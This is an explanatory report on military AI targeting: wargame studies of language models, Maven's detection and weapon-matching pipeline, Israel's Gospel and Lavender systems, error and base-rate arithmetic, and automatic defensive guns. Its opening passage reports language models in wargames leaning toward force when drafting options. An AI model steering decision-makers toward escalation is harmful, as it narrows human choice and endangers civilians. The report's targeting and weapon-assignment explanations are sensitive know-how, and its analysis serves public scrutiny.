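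In these games the model also has a head of state's authority, whereas in a staff it drafts options for officers who can reject them. The games can reveal a model's tendencies under given instructions and let researchers compare models with little effort before anyone relies on one, but they can't show how often a commander would follow a model's advice. To measure that, researchers would have to give working staffs plans from different models, without saying which model wrote which, and record what the commanders chose. The models' tendencies would still matter even if officers rejected every extreme proposal. If four of the five options involve force, a commander who picks the mildest use of force may think of it as the moderate choice.

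### How the list narrows the choice

Ohlund says the Air Force's tools are meant to present a "menu of decisions" to the right commander. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, which leaves about 0.6 seconds to read each one. Nobody can read that fast, so people depend on the ranking. The commander may see only the top three options, even though the software produced far more than a staff would.

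An option can drop out at several points. The data may omit a unit, the search may exclude a route that breaks a limit the commander would have relaxed, or the scoring may rank a slow plan too low. The options that remain may be nearly identical. Ten air strikes that differ only in their take-off times give a commander fewer real alternatives than an air strike, a blockade and a decision to wait.

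Defenders of these tools can reply that staffs have always discarded some plans before the commander sees any, and that officers leave out ideas because of habit, rank or what they think the commander wants to hear. Software can also widen the choice. A sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate an object, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He said he had not been trained to make full use of other services' equipment.

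Commanders have always chosen from a limited set of plans, and the software's list may well be better than one from an overworked or inexperienced staff. But a commander can ask the officers who drafted a plan what they rejected and why, and may hear them disagree. A ranked list doesn't allow this unless the software's designers make it record the rejected options and the reason for each rejection. Ten headquarters using the same software with the same scoring rule may also all overlook the same plan, whereas ten separate staffs would probably overlook different things.

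A staff can fix some of these problems by drafting one plan before looking at the software's list, asking for options that differ in kind, and running the search again with a limit removed. Each of these steps takes time, and armed forces are buying the software largely to save time.

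## How software finds targets in images and in records about people

Software now does much of the searching for targets. It produces target nominations, which propose an object or a person as a target before anyone approves a strike. Some of this software searches images for things with a recognisable shape, such as a tank. Other software searches phone data and other records for people whose data resembles that of known fighters. Mistakes in images are usually easier to catch, because an analyst can see that a supposed tank is a tractor. A plumber's phone record may look suspicious and give the analyst no sign of his job.

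### Why the Pentagon started Project Maven

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. Some recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Satellites add even more imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year.

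The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to use AI for this kind of work. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since. In 2026, Google agreed to supply its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software halved the gathering time, analysts would have about 17 times as long for analysis, but only if the command kept the same number of analysts and didn't ask them for more targets.

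### From labelled pictures to a box on the screen

Computer vision is software that detects and labels objects in images and video. To build a detector, developers collect pictures and have people draw a box around each object of interest and name it, for example "tank" or "lorry". During training, the program predicts the boxes and names, compares them with the human labels, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, it can draw boxes on new pictures. Developers hold back some labelled pictures from training to test the program.

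The program also gives each box a confidence score, often between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the object is a tank only if about 80% of the boxes with that score turn out to be right on images like the ones the unit is now using. Someone sets a threshold, and the software shows only the boxes that score above it. Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around the object, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

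Two measures describe how well this works. *Precision* is the share of marked objects that really are targets. *Recall* is the share of real targets that the software marks. Suppose a set of images contains 100 rocket launchers, and the detector gives these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Objects marked | Launchers among them | False marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
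| 0.9 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 95% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |

In this invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 finds 23 more launchers and adds 17 false marks. Lowering it again to 0.5 finds only 10 more launchers and adds 70 false marks. Detectors commonly behave this way, because the launchers still missed at 0.7 are the ones that look least like launchers.

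The best threshold depends on how much time an analyst has to check each mark. If there is time to examine every one, a command can set a low threshold and accept many false marks to avoid missing a launcher. If the analyst has only seconds, false marks are more dangerous, and the command may prefer a high threshold. The software will then miss more launchers, and the command may not notice. False marks show up on the screen, but to count the missed launchers, someone has to search the images in full, which is the job the software was meant to take over.

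### How well detectors work in the field

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are out of date, since developers have had more than two years to retrain the software. They also leave out the number of false marks, so they are of little use for judging precision.

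Even with its lower accuracy in 2024, the software could find more tanks than analysts could, because people cannot look at most of the images. Suppose tanks are spread evenly over ten drone feeds and the unit has only enough analysts to watch one. If the analysts find 84% of the tanks in that feed, they find about 8% of all the tanks. Software that scans all ten feeds at 60% finds 60% of them.

More recent claims are harder to compare. The 70% figure for the Ukrainian defence ministry's recognition software comes from the ministry itself and appears to describe recall. CSIS reports that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, and that it can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. However, the figures CSIS gives are for speed and staffing, which can both improve while accuracy stays the same.

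Snow makes targets harder for the program to recognise because it hides the edges and colours that the program relied on in training. Fog, smoke and low light have similar effects. If most of the training images show tanks on sand, the program may also have learned to treat sand as a sign of a tank. Developers can add pictures of tanks in snow to the training images, but they need to have those pictures before the first winter of a war.

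In unfamiliar terrain, a detector's mistakes are mainly false marks. When a detector trained in one region is used in another, the images will show farm machines, water tanks and lorries that were not in its training set. If the detector has only a few labels, it may give such an object the nearest one. An analyst who knows the region will probably reject the mark, but an analyst in a distant headquarters may not.

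Decoys cause a different kind of failure. An inflatable tank looks like a tank, so the software gives it a high score. Raising the score threshold doesn't help, and it may remove a real tank under a camouflage net while keeping the decoy on the screen. To expose the decoy, analysts need other evidence, such as a heat image, a radar return or tracks in the mud.

The size of the training set is a poor guide to how well a detector will handle all this. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker says its algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames. That is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate. Wood and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a weapon likely to kill people, though they acknowledge that the developers probably chose the frames with care. The choice of frames matters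 more than the running time. A thousand pictures of different tanks in different weather would teach the program much more than a thousand nearly identical frames of one tank crossing one field.

### How the Gospel proposes buildings

A picture can show that an object is a tank, but it rarely shows that a house contains a command post or that a man belongs to an armed group. To identify such targets, intelligence services have long combined photographs with intercepted calls, informants' reports and other records. Israel's military has automated much of this work, and two of its systems, the Gospel and Lavender, became widely known during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

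Much of the public information about the Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, comes from a Washington Post investigation of December 2024. Before the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts kept a "target bank" of precise coordinates. They had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day.

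The Gospel draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and social networks. One of the image algorithms looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank.

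The army announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. At Kohavi's rate of 100 a day, the system would have produced fewer than 3,000 in the four weeks since the war began. Either it had become much faster, or many of the targets came from the existing target bank and the army was also counting help with tasks other than finding them. The number is therefore weak evidence of how much of the searching the software did.

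It is also not evidence of accuracy. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the army's claim that the Gospel identified enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. It also reports critics' response that the system was unproven at best. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy.

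The Israeli army was under pressure to move quickly. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical analysis in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. The prime minister asked why it had not struck 5,000, but the army did not have that many approved targets.

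### How Lavender reportedly scores people

Lavender is software that suggests people as targets. Abraham (2024) first described it publicly in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

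The developers began with data about known members. The software found their shared characteristics, called features, and then scored everyone else by looking for the same features. People told the Washington Post, whose article the NZ Herald carried, that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target.

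In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. A tank detector learns from pictures with tanks and pictures without them. In positive-unlabelled learning, the developers have confirmed examples of only one group, in this case militants, and do not know who else belongs to it. The software measures how closely each remaining person resembles the confirmed militants.

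The confirmed militants are the ones Israeli intelligence had already found, and probably few of them avoided phones, so the software will tend to find more people like them. Without a list of confirmed civilians, the developers also cannot easily measure how many civilians the system flags.

Features can also mean different things in different contexts. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the army's Arabic-language systems failed to interpret key slang correctly. These faults were in the language software, but they can affect any later score that uses its output.

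### Why a small error rate can produce a long list of wrong names

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A system flags 90% of the fighters and 3% of everyone else. It flags 27,000 fighters, misses 3,000, and flags 29,100 of the other 970,000 adults. Only 48% of the 56,100 people it flags are fighters.

The result seems odd because 3% is a small error rate, but it applies to a group 32 times as large as the fighters. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population the *base rate*, and when it is low, false alarms easily outnumber correct ones. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.5% of non-fighters, it would list 4,850 of them, and 85% of the people on the list would be fighters. Raising that share to 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%.

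The overall accuracy of such a system can be misleading. With the 3% false-alarm rate, it classifies 967,900 of the million adults correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 97% accurate, but a system that never flagged anyone would also be 97% accurate.

War can greatly raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of fighters and 1% of other adults change phones within a month. That gives 9,000 fighters and 9,700 others, so nearly half of the people with new phones are fighters. In wartime, people flee, lose their phones or hand them to relatives. If 60% of fighters and 40% of other adults now change phones, that gives 18,000 fighters and 388,000 others, so only about 4% of the people with new phones are fighters. One of the officers told Abraham that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war. A system that combines many features will be less affected than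 one that relies on phone changes alone, but other features, such as moving house and losing contact with family, also become more common in war.

### What the officers said about the checks

According to the officers Abraham interviewed, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had flagged and judged that 90% had ties to Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

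The 90% figure measures precision, because the staff checked only people on the list. It already reflects the base rate, so the calculation that reduced the share to 48% does not apply. It does not measure how many fighters the system missed. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such ties. With a random sample of 300, the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points either way, which would put the number between about 2,500 and 5,000.

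There is a stronger reason to doubt that the 10% error rate applies to the full list. One officer said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. The people this adds have lower scores, so a larger share of them are likely to be mistakes. Suppose a list of 20,000 is 90% correct, and lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people of whom only 60% are fighters. The number of wrong names rises from 2,000 to 8,800, and the error rate from 10% to 24%. To know the true rate, the army would have had to take a new sample each time it moved the threshold.

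The most disputed testimony concerns what happened after the system flagged someone. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds checking that an alleged junior militant was a man, often by listening to a voice, and did not have to look at the underlying intelligence. Some kind of check on expected civilian casualties followed, and other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when the person entered his family home.

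The check for sex removes some mistakes. In the example of the million adults, if all the fighters are men and half of the 29,100 people wrongly flagged are women, the check removes 14,550 names and raises the share of fighters from 48% to 65%. But it can't identify the 14,550 men who remain on the list by mistake. The officers gave the example of a militant who had passed his phone to a son or brother.

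### The army's denial and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

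The part about prediction is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The lecturer described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the method is the same. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post.

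The claim about independent checks could accurately describe the rules, even if officers did not follow them. All the testimony is anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify it. The Post's later investigation gives a more varied picture. According to the NZ Herald article, analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation. Before the war, they needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war.

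In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Post's investigation in calling the reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. But the investigation also supports part of the earlier account. One person said the army halved the checking at the start of the war, which this person thought acceptable, but then sometimes skipped it entirely. At times, the same person said, the only confirmation required was that the target was male. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction.

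The most likely explanation for the two accounts seems to be that practice varied between units, weeks and types of target. The workload supports this. The Post's sources said about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If all 300 had vetted people for eight hours a day, they would have needed 77 days to check 37,000 names at five hours each, but less than a day at three minutes each. Long checks cannot have been the norm for the whole list during the first weeks, although the army may never have intended to strike everyone on it.

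How often officers made only the 20-second check is unknown. Both investigations relied on few sources compared with the number of people who worked on targets, and some sources may have spoken to both. The army could settle much of this by releasing records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

### Who counts as a fighter

These error rates depend on people agreeing about who is a fighter. Hamas governed Gaza as well as running an armed force, so it employed police officers and civil defence workers along with militants. One officer asked Abraham whether someone counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the organisation without pay, or if he used to belong to it.

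The IDF says a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group, such as the military wing of Hamas, or a person who takes a direct part in hostilities. The labels in Lavender's training data were reportedly looser. A source who worked with the team that trained the system said the data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, and that the team also called civil defence workers "Hamas operatives". The software then learned these people's communication patterns as signs of militancy, which made it more likely to flag other civilians with similar patterns.

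The choice of definition also changes the measured accuracy. Suppose reviewers check 300 flagged people and count 270 as correct, a precision of 90%. If 45 of those 270 are police officers or civil defence workers, a reviewer with a narrower definition would count only 225, a precision of 75% for the same list. In the army's own check, staff reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader test than membership of its military wing. When developers and reviewers share a broad definition, the developers' training labels can lead the system to flag a civil defence worker, and the reviewers will then count that as correct.

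Similar problems affect the records made after a strike. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile Turkish summary of +972's 2026 analysis, repeats +972's claim that the army recorded people as terrorists if the algorithm had flagged them and a strike had killed them. If that is correct, the records cannot reveal a mistaken identification. Ben Daniel also writes that the army's deputy chief of staff described all of the roughly 70,000 dead in Gaza as terrorists, a way of counting that would make almost any targeting system look accurate.

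A better test would fix the definition of a fighter before anyone looked at the results. Reviewers would then judge a random mix of flagged and unflagged people without seeing their scores, using evidence that the software had not used. They would need the unflagged people to estimate how many fighters the system misses. Fighters are rare among unflagged people, so reviewers would have to examine many of them, and each case would take far longer than 20 seconds.

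## How a detected target is matched to a weapon and approved

After an analyst accepts a detection, a headquarters still has to determine the target's exact position, choose a weapon, get approval, send the order and check the damage. In the US military, Maven Smart System now connects all these steps. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number at more than 100,000 by September 2026, double the January figure. The Pentagon is giving accounts to every command and to the National Guard Bureau, so not all users work on strikes.

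### The screens, from alert to damage check

Much of what the public knows about the screens comes from a demonstration that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to a press report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the demonstration showed satellite images on a map with other feeds, including one that tracks flights. Stanley narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot. He said a user puts a detected object forward as a target with a "left click, right click, left click."

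The car then becomes an entry on a target board. The board's columns are deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete, according to a summary of the video on the website Flecto. The summary appears to be machine-written and could contain errors, but its steps are in the same order as in CSIS's description of Maven.

The target also needs coordinates. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an enthusiastic account on a military news site, reports that the software attaches a position to each detection. When several sensors detect the same object, data fusion combines their reports into one. A standard method weights each report by one over its squared error. If a drone locates a lorry to within 10 metres and a radar to within 20, the weights are 1/100 and 1/400, so the drone's report counts four times as much. The combined error is 1/√(1/100 +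 1/400), or about 9 metres, less than either sensor's alone.

That holds only if both sensors saw the same lorry. If there were two lorries 30 metres apart, the method would report a single lorry 6 metres from the one the drone saw. A worse mix-up can happen when an intercepted call locates an enemy commander to within 200 metres and a drone sees one car in that area. The car's position may be accurate to a metre, but that is no evidence that the commander is in it.

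Next, the software ranks the aircraft, guns and other weapons that could carry out the strike. According to Sandboxx, it takes into account which munition suits the target, how long an aircraft would take to arrive, what the aircraft is carrying, and where friendly troops are. The user can compare the options by time, distance and fuel. In Stanley's demonstration, the software recommended a .50-calibre machine gun on a Stryker armoured vehicle.

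A person then approves or refuses. Flecto describes the user answering yes or no when asked to nominate the target, approve the top weapon and approve the course of action. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an account by Katrina Manson, author of a book about Project Maven. An army artillery targeter told her he was sceptical at first, but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

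After approval, the order to fire goes out over a data link. Maven first sent fire orders to a HIMARS rocket launcher in a test in 2020, Sandboxx reports, and by 2023 it was generating artillery missions in real operations in the Middle East. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan (2026) reports a Palantir representative's example in which the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets on a phone or tablet. Another Palantir representative said the military decides how much of this to automate, within the law.

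Finally, the user watches the effect through the same sensor feeds and records the damage. Stanley said staff used to carry out this sequence in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. The F-16 pilot Heather Penny has said that in earlier wars in the Middle East, aircraft could circle for hours while waiting for an order to release weapons.

### What the exercises measured

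The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven's targeting functions in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images, and a Marine missile unit then struck it. Passing the target from one system to the other took 743 minutes, a general told Army Times (*This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*). By 2024, it took less than a minute.

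Those figures seem to cover only the time taken to hand over data, not the time anyone spent deciding whether to fire. A faster handover also does not help distinguish a decoy from a real tank. Flecto attributes the speed largely to seven years of work on a common data format, which lets each program read the previous one's output.

Probasco, whose team watched one of the exercises in 2023, writes that by then the software could highlight images for analysts to review, help soldiers identify and choose targets, carry the request through the chain of command to the firing unit, and store the damage assessment. She mentions filtering out unlawful targets only as something the soldiers practised. When bad weather or other conditions made a detection algorithm less accurate, the soldiers asked the developers to improve it or switched it off.

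### What language models added

Computer vision draws boxes around objects and labels them. A language model lets an officer ask about them in ordinary words, for example which air-defence vehicles have moved since yesterday. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts work out what an enemy intends.

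According to CSIS, the tools include Maven Threads, which answers questions about documents that users upload; Agent Studio, which provides assistants that have access to an organisation's data and software; and Maven Logic, which lets people build functions on a language model without writing code. Another tool helps staff check which intelligence the rules allow them to share with allies. These functions ran on Anthropic's Claude at the start of the Iran war, but the Pentagon has since moved to replace it after a dispute over limits on its use.

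US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in Maven during the first two weeks of the Iran war, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). One of them summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, work that used to occupy four or five people for hours. About half the applications stayed in use. These claims all come from one interview with the command's own data chief.

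Manson reports a much larger effect for targeting. She says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them. An anonymous official in her book credits language models with a fivefold increase in speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. These are probably two versions of the same claim. It is unclear what counts as processing. It could mean that software has compared a detection with other records, or that a person has decided to accept or reject it.

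The time a person needs for checking may not fall at the same rate. An analyst can check the label "tank" against the picture next to it. If a language model matches a convoy to last week's ammunition deliveries, the analyst has to find and read the detections behind the match, which takes much longer.

### Intelligence that no analyst has checked

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps for the US government, has issued some products that no person worked on. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a standard label for products that have "not been touched by human hands", as quoted by ExecutiveGov. That September he said Maven would start sending commanders such intelligence, produced with language models, by June 2026.

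Products made without human work therefore existed a year before that date. It is less clear whether the new ones for Maven arrived on time, because the agency does not appear to have publicly announced their start or a delay. The *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* to Congress (Bredenkamp, 2026) describes a process that still includes people, in which computer vision detects objects and analysts sort, study and distribute the results. Bredenkamp, who now directs the agency, expects its data volume to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If the number of analysts doesn't grow with it, more products will go out unchecked.

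The label is useful to a commander who reads the product itself. But it may be lost when Maven combines the product with other reports into one map symbol, unless the software carries the label over.

### Matching several weapons to several targets

When a headquarters has many targets and many weapons, the best weapon for one target may be needed more elsewhere. Operations researchers have studied this weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. In its textbook form, the software looks for the assignment that minimises

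Σⱼ *Vⱼ* × Πᵢ (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)^*xᵢⱼ*

Here *Vⱼ* is the value of target *j*, and *pᵢⱼ* is the chance that weapon *i* destroys it. *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if weapon *i* is assigned to target *j* and 0 otherwise, and each weapon can be assigned to only one target. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the product is the chance that a target survives everything fired at it. Multiplying that chance by the target's value and adding the results for all targets gives the total value the enemy can expect to keep.

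Suppose the targets are a radar worth 10 and a depot worth 6. Weapon A has a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.5 chance of destroying the depot. For weapon B the chances are 0.6 and 0.7. If both weapons fire, there are four possible plans:

| Weapon A | Weapon B | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Depot | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8 |
| Depot | Radar | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7.0 |
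| Radar | Radar | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 = 6.8 |
| Depot | Depot | 10 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.9 |

The software would recommend A for the radar and B for the depot. With 20 weapons and 20 targets there are more than 10²⁶ possible plans, so practical software finds a good plan, but not necessarily the best one, as it does in transport planning.

Stanley's demonstration showed a recommendation for a single target, and public accounts of Maven do not explain how it handles several at once. Ranking weapons for one target at a time can waste them. In a variation of the example, A has a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.7 chance of destroying the depot, while B's chances are 0.75 and 0.1. A user who deals with the radar first will choose A, the slightly better weapon, and have only B left for the depot. The expected surviving target value is then 2 + 5.4 = 7.4. Using B on the radar and A on the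 depot reduces it to 2.5 + 1.8 = 4.3.

The formula also assumes that all the weapons fire at once. If a unit can check the damage after each shot, it may save ammunition. Take a target worth 10 and two missiles that each have a 0.6 chance of destroying it. Firing both leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.4² = 1.6. Firing one, checking, and firing again only if the target survived also leaves 1.6 but uses 1.4 missiles on average. But if the check wrongly reports a quarter of surviving targets as destroyed, the expected surviving value rises to 2.2. A headquarters that trusts automated damage reports may not notice this loss.

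### The numbers that people enter first

The software calculates the plan, but people have to decide what each target is worth. If the staff in the original example had valued the depot at 1 instead of 6, the best plan would have been to fire both weapons at the radar. The officer who sets the values may do so days before the strike and never see it.

The chances of destruction come from tests and weaponeers' estimates, which can also be wrong. If A's true chance against the radar is 0.4, the recommended plan leaves 7.8 instead of 3.8, and swapping the weapons would have been better.

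The formula doesn't account for civilians. If B is a large bomb and there are flats beside the depot, the software will still recommend B for the depot unless it is given further instructions. If the staff forbid that combination, the best remaining plan is to fire both weapons at the radar and leave the depot alone. This plan is 3 points worse by the software's measure, because the surviving value rises from 3.8 to 6.8.

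Designers could instead add a penalty for each expected civilian death. Suppose the staff expect the bomb to kill two civilians. With a penalty of 1 per death, bombing the depot scores 3.8 + 2 = 5.8 and is still the best plan. With a penalty of 2, it scores 7.8, and the software selects a plan that spares the depot. Someone has to choose the penalty, which then applies to every attack until someone changes it. Commanders already weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the law of war requires, but they do so for a particular attack. Public accounts of Maven don't explain whether it uses fixed limits, penalties or neither.

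Fixed limits depend on accurate records. A ban on striking schools does not protect a school that the database lists as a barracks. Records can go out of date when a building changes use. According to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), US forces reportedly struck a school in a former military complex on the first day of the Iran war.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is still Probasco's, that 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. Her study is mainly about how the Army developed the software and deliberately leaves out operational details. It does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets, the speed or the share of correct decisions.

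It also compares exercises in 2023 and 2024 with a war. Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with units firing at practice targets, with no real enemy or civilians nearby. The 2003 cell had to work day and night through an invasion. To keep 20 people on duty around the clock, a command needs about 60, even if each works 56 hours a week.

The count of 20 also leaves out some people whose work the cell relied on. At least 21 companies contributed to the system, and Palantir engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises. People also had to label the images used to train the detectors. Some of the 2003 staff's work moved to these people rather than disappearing.

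Later accounts have made the claim sound firmer without adding new measurements. Army Times wrote that the 20 soldiers managed the same workload as the 2003 cell. In an interview quoted by Sandboxx, Palantir's Chad Wahlquist spoke of 2,000 intelligence officers who would "normally" do the job, although the study refers to staff in general and to one exceptional cell.

Maven probably still reduced the staff needed by a large amount. Even if a fair count found that it needed 200 people, the staff would have shrunk by 90%. The exercises are good evidence that the software removed a lot of searching and retyping, but they can't establish a ratio of 100 to 1 or show that the smaller cell made equally good decisions.

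### How quickly US forces struck targets in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, was a much larger test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pigman cites a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Harper reports that Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages 342 a day, or about 324 excluding the first day's 1,000, which is consistent with the CSIS estimate.

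How much of this pace came from Maven is uncertain. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not show how it calculated the earlier figure. A country that chooses when to start a war can prepare its target list in advance, so staff had probably selected many of the first day's targets weeks or months earlier. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and fuel. Pigman assumes Maven played a central part, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it performed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, confirmed only that they used a variety of AI tools to sift data, and said people always made the final decision to strike.

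Reports often mix up figures for nominating, processing and striking targets, partly because the number 1,000 keeps recurring:

| Figure | What it counts | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | Army goal in 2024 | Probasco |
| Up to 1,000 an hour | Targets nominated | Claimed capability | Sandboxx |
| 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets processed | Claimed capability before and after language models | GZERO Media |
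| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | First day of the Iran war | CSIS |
| 300 to 500 a day | Targets struck | After three weeks of the war | Pigman |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Pentagon total | Harper |

At 1,000 an hour, Maven would nominate 24,000 targets a day, almost five times the 5,000 that Manson says it can process. The two figures may count different things, or Sandboxx may have reported the Army's goal as an existing capability. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, the later strikes in Iran used at most a tenth of that capacity. Weapons, aircraft, a shortage of worthwhile targets or decisions not to attack must then have limited the pace of the strikes, and faster software would have done little to increase it.

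### Seconds for each decision

If the Army reached its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, one approver would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people dividing the decisions among themselves would have 72 seconds for each. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to review every target, the same twenty people would have 24 seconds for each review.

The actual pace in Iran allowed more time. A single approver working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each of the first day's 1,000 strikes, and three to five minutes for each at the later rate of 300 to 500 a day. But approvers also spend time on targets they reject. With four rejections for every approval, the first day's average would fall to 17 seconds per nomination.

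These averages do not show how long anyone spent on a target. Several commanders may share the authority to approve strikes, and a staff can examine a planned target for days before the attack. Approvers can also divide their time unevenly. If 900 of the 1,000 nominations in an hour are obvious mistakes that take one second each to reject, 45 minutes remain for the other 100, or 27 seconds each. To use that time well, the approver must recognise which nominations need a closer look, and may not realise that a civilian lorry labelled "rocket launcher" with a high confidence score needs one.

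## How drones take over the last stretch of an attack

Pilots used to steer small attack drones by hand until impact. Now, once a person has approved a strike, software often flies the last few seconds. Some defensive weapons have had far more autonomy than this for decades.

### Weapons that fire without approval for each shot

Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, has protected US warships since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects an incoming missile, calculates whether the missile threatens the ship, fires, and stops when the missile is gone.

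The automatic mode exists because there is little time to react. Suppose a missile flies just above the waves at 300 metres per second and the ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away. It will arrive in 83 seconds. If the gun is effective only over the last 1.5 kilometres, it has five seconds to fire. A missile three times as fast would arrive in 28 seconds and leave the gun less than two, so an officer who had to approve each burst would probably be too late. Missile-defence crews have the same problem, and the US Army's Patriot system has a mode in which it launches interceptors unless an operator stops it.

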